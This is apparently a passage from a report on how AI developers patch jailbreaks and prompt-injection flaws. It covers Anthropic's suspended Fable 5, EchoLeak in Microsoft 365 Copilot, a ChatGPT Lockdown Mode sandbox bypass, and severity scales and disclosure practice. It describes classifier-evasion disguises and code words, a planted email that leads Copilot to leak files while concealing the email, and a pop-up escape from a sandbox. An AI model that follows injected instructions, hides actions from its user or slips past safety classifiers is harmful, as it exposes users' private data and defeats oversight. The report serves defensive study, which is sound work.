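The government held that Anthropic had refused a reasonable request. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Politico reported that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to get the model withdrawn voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Politico also reported a senior White House official as saying that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings and that the controls were a last resort, according to We Got This Covered.

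A source familiar with Anthropic gave Herrera and Nolan a different account of the day, saying the company had no sign that the government saw a national security threat before the Commerce Department gave it a 90-minute deadline. There may have been both a day of informal calls and a formal 90-minute deadline. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had at first said it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Officials who wanted an immediate fix could easily have taken "this is minor" as a refusal.

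The officials had a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and someone had got past the safeguards within days. Nobody could be sure on the first day how much further a skilled attacker might take the technique. According to Nolan, an administration official also told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

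Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. In its statement on the day of the order, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. After two weeks of further testing, Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

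Anthropic is probably right about the value of what Amazon obtained. If a small model already on sale can write the same code, withdrawing a larger one doesn't keep that code from anyone. However, this comparison doesn't show how much the technique would have yielded on harder tasks. A test that every model passes can't distinguish a harmless bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its announcement doesn't describe any test of the technique on tasks that weaker models fail.

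The government's order also fitted the flaw badly. It restricted only foreigners, although Americans could exploit a jailbreak just as easily. It blocked everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

Other worries may explain the government's reaction. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National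 Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the government's reaction purely as a measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Withdrawing a model is the fastest patch. It reduces the attack success rate to zero, but it also blocks every harmless request. Anthropic says Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Anthropic could instead have sent every request for code review to an older model until a better classifier was ready. This would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. It isn't clear that officials would have accepted this, since press accounts say they were asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer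 knows how to build.

The order could also make future repairs harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that it might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects a minor finding to get its product recalled has less reason to share the finding or to invite people to look for more.

### The safety margin

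Anthropic's judgement that the flaw was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. Some requests about computer security are clearly harmful, such as asking for a complete set of tools to break into a system. Others are ambiguous, such as asking the model to find vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers need to do. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block both kinds in Fable 5. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

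Besides catching borderline requests, the margin weakens some jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and everything the developer really wants to stop scores above 70. If the classifier blocks only scores above 70, a disguise that lowers scores by 10 will get a harmful request through by turning its 75 into a 65. If the classifier blocks everything above 40, that disguise fails, and the attacker needs one that lowers the score by at least 35. The 10-point disguise still works on requests that would otherwise score between 40 and 50, but these are probably harmless.

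The drawback is that the classifier blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. Even before Amazon's report, many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's June statement.

In this scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or sometimes the ambiguous requests just beyond it, while a more serious one unblocks something clearly harmful. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

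This arrangement is sensible, but a wide margin helps only against disguises that lower the score a little. An attack that hides the subject completely, such as with code words the classifier doesn't recognise, could lower the score from 75 to 5, which even a very wide margin wouldn't catch. A margin also makes the company's own reports harder to interpret. If most of what a classifier blocks is harmless, most successful bypasses will look harmless too, and the developer has to work out which of them could lead to something harmful. The industry had no agreed scale for judging this in June 2026, although Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft one.

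### What the new classifier did and did not fix

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training an improved safety classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

This figure measures only whether the patch works against the attack it was built for. The announcement gives no results for held-out attacks, such as rewritten prompts or different routes to the same behaviour. It also omits the number of attempts behind the figure and what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

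The patch may cover more than the reported prompts, because Anthropic says it aimed the classifier at a behaviour. A classifier that recognised any attempt to find vulnerabilities would also stop reworded requests. But one that had mostly learned the wording of Amazon's prompts could have the same 99% score and fail on the first variation. Anthropic could have checked which kind it had by giving the Amazon researchers the new version and a few days to get their technique working again.

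CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards independently. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the system as a whole and supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards were not carelessly designed. But since the old version got the same praise despite its flaw, the verdict offers little evidence about how much the patch improved things. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how long CAISI tested the safeguards or what success rates it found.

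When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so a user who tried Amazon's technique after the patch might still get a similar answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped it. If Anthropic is right that the reported answers were harmless, this doesn't matter, and the patch did little for security in that case. The patch is more useful if the technique could have given users access to abilities that only Fable 5 has, which was the officials' concern.

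The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for either version. Programmers who use AI agents would notice even a small increase, because agents send many requests. If the patch flagged an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, an agent that sent 200 a day would have about one more flagged each day. The switch to Opus 4.8 makes each false positive less disruptive, because the programmer still gets an answer from a weaker model, whereas a refusal would have stopped the work.

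On 30 June Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier to reduce these interruptions, but set no target or date. The obvious method is to train it on more harmless examples, as Anthropic suggested for biology in 2025. Without a published starting rate, outsiders would struggle to judge any improvement.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Fable 5 repair was fast partly because the model was offline and the whole company wanted it back. Microsoft took much longer to fix EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw that could have exposed companies' private files.

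Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. It answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents. Researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how it operates. In January 2025 they found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send private data to the attacker. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email, without the victim clicking on anything. It could also keep Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the victim would have had little reason for suspicion.

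Microsoft had already protected Copilot with a classifier for prompt injections, a filter on the links in its answers, and a rule restricting which websites its interface could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of these. The layers didn't help much here because each had its own gap, and the researchers could look for the gaps one at a time.

Aim reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft's security response centre in January. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft first tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim waited until the repair was finished before publishing on 11 June. Goldman gives the total as five months, which fits the time from the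 report to publication, but the repair was complete about four months after the report.

Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the fix had taken very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay mostly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem and the fix to them, because the type of flaw was new. Benchmarks don't include this kind of delay, because the defence starts learning as soon as it receives an example. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws, which also involved ordinary software, in one business day. A quick repair is therefore possible, but the company needs people who know what to do with the report.

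The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe changed the product around the model. Copilot began removing certain links and embedded images from material that came from outside the organisation. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. The second change protects better, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads. It also makes Copilot less useful, since it may miss a customer's complaint or a supplier's quotation.

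Neither change enables the model to distinguish instructions from data. Gruss thinks that agents will stay vulnerable until developers either redesign them or surround them with strict controls. A later Copilot flaw fits this view. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw, found by the security company Varonis, in which a specially made link could trigger a prompt injection and extract the user's data. This suggests that closing one route left others open, but it doesn't show that the EchoLeak patch had failed, because the new attack arrived through a link rather than an email.

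Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. How reassuring this is depends on how likely Microsoft was to notice any exploitation. Suppose the chance of exploitation was 5% before Microsoft checked. Finding nothing lowers it to about 0.5% if the checks would have caught exploitation 90% of the time, but only to about 4.5% if they would have caught it 10% of the time. Microsoft was in a good position to look because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services, but the attack was designed to be inconspicuous.

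### The bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode defends against data theft by restricting the product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as an optional setting for people with greater security needs. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access, file downloads and agent mode. This should leave few ways for private data to leak, even if a prompt injection succeeds. OpenAI first offered the setting to large organisations and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026.

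Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode that had little to do with the model. Since February 2026, ChatGPT had been able to display a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to keep a page's code away from the rest of the application. A flaw in how the sandbox handled pop-up windows let a malicious page open one that escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

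The consequences were worst in an older version of the desktop app, where a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could have sent a user's entire chat history to an attacker if the user just talked to it, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026). In other versions of the attack, the pop-up imitated a ChatGPT update or login page to trick the user into downloading malware or entering a password.

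OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had fixed the flaw. Check Point retested the technique and found that it no longer worked. It published its findings on 5 November, seven weeks after OpenAI reported the fix. Duggan notes that Check Point's report describes no exploitation and that it isn't known whether there was any. Neither Duggan's account nor The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) gives the date Check Point first told OpenAI about the flaw, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI responded.

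The flaw can't be older than the preview feature, so users were exposed for at most about seven months. For people with personal accounts who turned on Lockdown Mode as soon as it reached them, the protection may have been incomplete for up to 15 weeks. People who use such a setting probably have the most sensitive data, and they may have entered information they would otherwise have withheld.

This repair is a clear example of a patch that stops more than the reported attack. The original design let the preview open windows, but intercepted the usual command for doing so and asked the user for approval. The researchers found another way to issue the command. OpenAI removed the preview's permissions to open pop-up windows and to let them escape the sandbox, rather than blocking only the method the researchers had found and waiting for someone to find the next. Engineers can check that a permission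 is gone without having to predict which method an attacker would use. Users also seem to lose little, since few need a preview that opens new windows.

This patch covered only one kind of flaw. A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same preview feature, which could let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared conversation and clicked once. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities. Check Point had also reported an earlier flaw that could leak private conversations from ChatGPT through the environment where it runs code. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had fixed it on 20 February 2026. Each repair may have been sound, but every new feature that displays or runs outside material gives attackers another place to look for flaws.

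### Comparing the repair times

| | Claude Fable 5 | EchoLeak | Lockdown Mode bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer learned of the flaw | By about 11 June 2026 | January 2025 | No date in press accounts |
| Repair in use | 1 July 2026 | May 2025 | 18 September 2026 |
| Time from report to repair | About three weeks | About four months | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 12 June 2026, before the repair | 11 June 2025 | 5 November 2026 |
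| Known exploitation | None confirmed | None | None |
| Main side effect | Nearly three weeks offline, then more false positives | Less use of outside material | Previews can't open pop-up windows |

The engineering for Fable 5 probably took less than the full three weeks. Anthropic has said it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, and the rest of the time may have gone on negotiation and government testing. It didn't publish the date the new classifier was ready, so outsiders can't tell how long each part took. In the EchoLeak case, by contrast, most of the delay seems to have come from inside Microsoft.

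Users can be at risk for a shorter or longer time than it takes to repair a flaw after it is reported. Anthropic's users couldn't exploit the flaw after 12 June because the model was offline. Copilot remained in use for the whole four months, and its flaw had existed for an unknown period before Aim found it. The whole period of exposure matters for protecting customers, but outsiders usually learn only about the part that begins with a report.

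Cases like these are valuable because they include things that experiments leave out, such as the search for the right team at Microsoft or the loss of a product that hospitals were using. They are much less useful for estimating how well patching usually works, because security researchers normally wait for a repair before they publish, as Aim did. Most published flaws have therefore been fixed before the public hears of them.

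The same custom makes average repair times look shorter than they are. Suppose researchers report ten flaws on the same day, and the developers fix seven of them after one month and three after a year. Six months after the report, only the first seven will have been published, and the average repair time will appear to be one month, although the true average is 4.3 months. Flaws that developers never fix may never appear in the record.

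Attackers also don't report the flaws they find, so if one had found a flaw like EchoLeak and used it sparingly, the public record would look the same as it does now. Once someone reports a technique, developers can partly make up for this by searching their records for earlier uses of it. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to do this in June 2026, because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days and the company was keeping 30 days of data. Its announcement doesn't mention such a search. A published result could have shown whether anyone had used the technique before Amazon reported it, and might have settled the suspicion about a China-linked group.

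## How reported flaws are rated, shared and scheduled for repair

A developer that repairs flaws in the order people report them will sometimes work on trivial ones while a dangerous one waits. Suppose 20 reports arrive together, only one is serious, and the team can fix two a week. If the team works in random order, it will take a little over five weeks on average to fix the serious flaw. If someone sorts the reports first, the fix takes half a week plus the time spent sorting. But a serious flaw wrongly rated as minor could go to the back of the queue and wait ten weeks.

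Most reports probably concern minor flaws, as Anthropic expects for Fable 5, which has a wide safety margin. Others don't describe a real flaw. In the May 2026 rules of its bounty programme for code and infrastructure, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and warns that it may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI writers.

Several reports can also share one cause. In the same rules, Anthropic said it was working on a broader repair for flaws that let Claude Code, its programming agent, run commands without the usual permission request. It still accepted reports of these flaws, but would probably close as duplicates any that the broader repair would fix. A single broad repair is likely to be better than dozens of small patches, but each flaw stays open until the whole project is finished.

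### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The dispute over Amazon's finding showed that companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below it.

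A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
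| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level.

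A jailbreak that is twice as useful and twice as easy to obtain should be about four times as dangerous. Adding scores can reflect this, because adding points on a logarithmic scale multiplies the risks. If each point stood for a threefold increase, for example, scores of 2 and 1 would together mean 3² × 3¹ = 27 times the risk. Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic only in spirit, so these figures are illustrative. The comparison with multiplication helps explain why capability gain has its own rule. A technique that gives attackers nothing new is harmless even if everyone knows it, but without that rule it could still get a high total from the other three axes.

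Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain measures how much a technique adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting skill the technique requires. A technique that only an experienced jailbreaker can operate, but that speeds up professional hackers, would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two.

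The calculated level is a floor, so assessors can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the weakness will take a long time to patch, or if the weakness becomes much worse in combination with another open flaw. The rule stops a company from announcing a lower level than it calculated, but not from choosing low scores on the axes in the first place.

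In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless example of SQL injection, of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

### Why a rating can go out of date

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

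If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The attacker could have broken into a huge number of systems whose owners did not know they were at risk. Jailbreaking a model to find the same flaw today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

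However, the rating in the Log4Shell example applies to a single output, whereas a triage team has to rate a technique. A technique that has so far found only Log4Shell might later find an unknown flaw, so assessors also need to know what it can do on harder tasks, as with Amazon's technique.

A moving baseline could also delay repairs if several companies use it. Suppose one jailbreak works on two companies' models and gives attackers something they can't get anywhere else. If each company counts the other's model as an existing tool, both will rate the capability gain as zero and neither will hurry to fix the flaw, even though attackers would lose the ability if both did. Assessors could avoid this by excluding from the baseline anything other companies are also trying to block.

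### Criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave them a shared way to describe severity but was a poor guide to what to fix first. Its base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government no longer bases its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS.

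According to Resilient Cyber, the jailbreak scale has a similar gap because none of its four axes measures what the model can access. The same technique is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

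The more serious complaint is that developers rate the severity of their own models' flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies are willing to listen to FAR.AI but tend to dispute severity even with it, and that companies alone set the timetable for updates.

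This testimony comes from one side of these disputes, and researchers also have reasons to overrate what they find, such as bounties and reputation. If both sides have a stake in the rating, the case for an outside grader is stronger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Published statistics would include cases where company leaders overruled the expert, so a company could still underrate a flaw but would have trouble hiding that it did so regularly.

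They support the CJS scale itself and want equivalents for other dangerous subjects. A biology scale would be especially useful because Anthropic still grades biology reports against an internal rubric.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system that also resembles CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria seem very similar to three of Anthropic's four axes. An industry-backed scale makes it less likely that every developer will invent its own, but the companies would still be setting the standard for their own products.

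Resilient Cyber would prefer work on the scale to move to an organisation such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is already drafting a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

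### Reporting channels and response times

Before anyone can rate a jailbreak, the person who found it has to get it to the right team. The rules vary a good deal, even within one company:

| Channel | Who can take part | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code and infrastructure | Open to outside researchers | Bounties | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
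| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Bounties | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |

All three Anthropic programmes run through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. The biology programme, called the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays only for new universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers to a set of harmful questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and can submit reports at any time. The programme for hacking jailbreaks, which Anthropic started after the suspension of Fable 5, is much more open but doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. Another possible reason is that a published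 biology jailbreak could do more lasting harm, since nobody can patch people against a disease the way they can patch software.

For code and infrastructure, Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days and do its best to complete the investigation promptly, but it gives no deadline for the repair. It monitors jailbreak reports round the clock, which could shorten the wait considerably at weekends. Otherwise, a report that arrived at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours for someone to start work at 9 a.m. on Monday.

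Anthropic has also promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. This bar is so high that any developer would presumably act at once without having promised to. Deadlines for medium and high ratings would be more informative, because a company is more likely to be tempted to wait when nothing terrible has happened yet.

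Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply. The email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which let them complain about an answer but not explain the technique that produced it.

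Google says it refuses jailbreak reports because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and experiments by Peng and colleagues support this for classifiers. Google's argument is stronger for changes to the model itself, but a slow repair is still a weak reason to refuse a report.

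Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from inviting reports. If a company has a written record that its model gave out weapons instructions, someone harmed later could use the record to show negligence. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it might explain some of the companies' silence, although they have no direct evidence.

### When one technique affects several companies

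A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others. Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, and many jailbreaks exploit abilities that every capable model has, such as reading a cipher or playing a role. Companies differ more in how well they defend their products.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured this difference by testing, under identical conditions, what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried. Other attacks may still work, since AISI's experts found universal hacking jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of their own tests. An attacker who fails against a well-defended model can apparently switch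 to another capable one very cheaply, so one company's fast patch may do little for public safety.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, counts the number of affected companies when it rates a jailbreak. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique works on, and *BM* is the share of tested models it works on. *RT* is how well the technique carries over to other subjects, and *FD* is how dangerous the answers are. If a technique works on models from all five tested companies instead of just one, *BV* rises from 0.2 to 1, which adds two points to a score out of ten. Any increase in *BM* would add more. In Anthropic's draft, breadth means the range of hacking tasks, so the technique could get the same rating whether it works on one company's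 models or all five companies'.

Secrecy rules can stop companies from learning about flaws in their models. Anthropic lets people who report code flaws or hacking jailbreaks tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether people in the biology programmes, which have broader non-disclosure agreements, may do the same. A researcher with a biology jailbreak that works on four companies' models might therefore have to choose one company to tell.

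The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member usually leads to repairs at the others.

Sharing an attack also raises the chance that it leaks before everyone has fixed it. If each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. That risk is probably worth accepting for a technique that already works against every company's models, but much less so for one that affects a single company. Companies could also pool examples for training classifiers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. They would need to screen the pool carefully, because a corrupted example of the kind Huang and colleagues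 studied could weaken several companies' classifiers at once.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take reports all year, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would keep each flaw secret for a set period while companies repair it, and later publish how long each company took. That would give the public average repair times that don't depend on which researchers chose to publish. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can still decline to respond.

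### The US government's clearinghouse

The US government also has a new clearinghouse, mainly for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and willing companies. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and decide which patches should come first. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model found a software flaw as serious as Log4Shell, the clearinghouse would be the right place to report that flaw, but it has no stated duty to deal with the jailbreak.

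The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities (White House, 2026). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

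Anthropic has agreed to take part. Separately, it has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. This second promise is more relevant to patching AI models, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks count as significant, which is another reason why it matters who assigns severity ratings.

### Publishing an attack or withholding it

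Researchers who find a jailbreak can publish it at once, keep it secret until the developer has fixed it, or never publish it. Early publication warns users and pressures the developer but also gives attackers the technique. Secrecy works well only if the developer fixes the flaw soon.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker independently discovers the technique. If the developer needs ten days to fix the flaw, the chance that an attacker discovers the technique before the fix is under 2%, and publishing early would be reckless. If the developer takes six months, the chance is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Publication might then force a fix within days, but every attacker who reads about the technique could use it until then. The case for publishing early is therefore strongest when a company ignores reports, and even then a researcher could first contact a government body or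 CERT/CC.

Software researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it a limited time, often a few months, to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Anthropic (2026) follows this practice when it uses Claude to find flaws in other people's open-source software. But participants in its biology programme have no right to publish after a flaw is fixed.

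Publishing a jailbreak can be riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw. A patched jailbreak may work again after small changes, so the old prompt gives attackers something to work from. The same prompt may also still work on another company's model, or on a model that people have already downloaded and nobody can update. But a developer can update its own hosted model for everyone at once, so publication doesn't expose customers who haven't installed a patch, as it often does with other software.

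These reasons justify keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret, but not the existence of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Such a description could give the flaw's severity, the companies affected and how long each took to respond, without helping an attacker much. It would also give researchers some public credit. Without credit or fair payment, some researchers will publish immediately or decline to take part, and Anthropic has warned that some might sell jailbreaks on a black market.

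Publishing a flaw doesn't necessarily settle how serious it is, either. In June 2026 the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5. The most serious allegation was that the model had explained how to exploit low-level software flaws, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic replied that the material gave no meaningful help with sophisticated attacks, and the public record did not confirm a universal jailbreak. A technique already public gets the full score for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, but the company's reply implies a capability gain of about zero, which would make it CJS-0. An independent expert with the prompts and access to the model could have checked the capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models.

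## Tests of whether a patch stops attacks it has not seen

After patching a jailbreak, a developer needs to know whether the patch also stops attacks other than the one reported. The value of a test depends on how much its attacks differ from the ones used to make the patch, and on whether the attacker can respond to the patch.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Take the tutoring chatbot that wrote a pupil's history essay when the pupil asked for a play in which a character reads the essay aloud. Suppose the supplier trains a classifier on this prompt and some generated variants. It could then test the patch in any of these ways:

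| Test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | Send the reported request again | The reported prompt no longer works |
| New wordings | Ask for the same play in different words | The patch doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| A held-out variant | Ask for a radio interview or a courtroom speech, with neither in the training examples | The patch covers some modifications of the technique |
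| A held-out family | Write the request in code, after training only on role play | The patch detects something that different techniques share |
| An adaptive attacker | Someone who knows how the patch works keeps trying to get an essay | Attackers of similar skill would probably need more effort than this one spent |

The weaker tests support only narrow claims. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the repaired Fable 5 classifier, for example, applies only to the reported technique. Peng and colleagues went further by testing held-out variants.

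Whether an attack is a variant or belongs to a new family is a matter of judgement. Peng and colleagues counted a request in a different code as a variant, but another researcher might count it as a new family. Developers should therefore describe in general terms what they left out.

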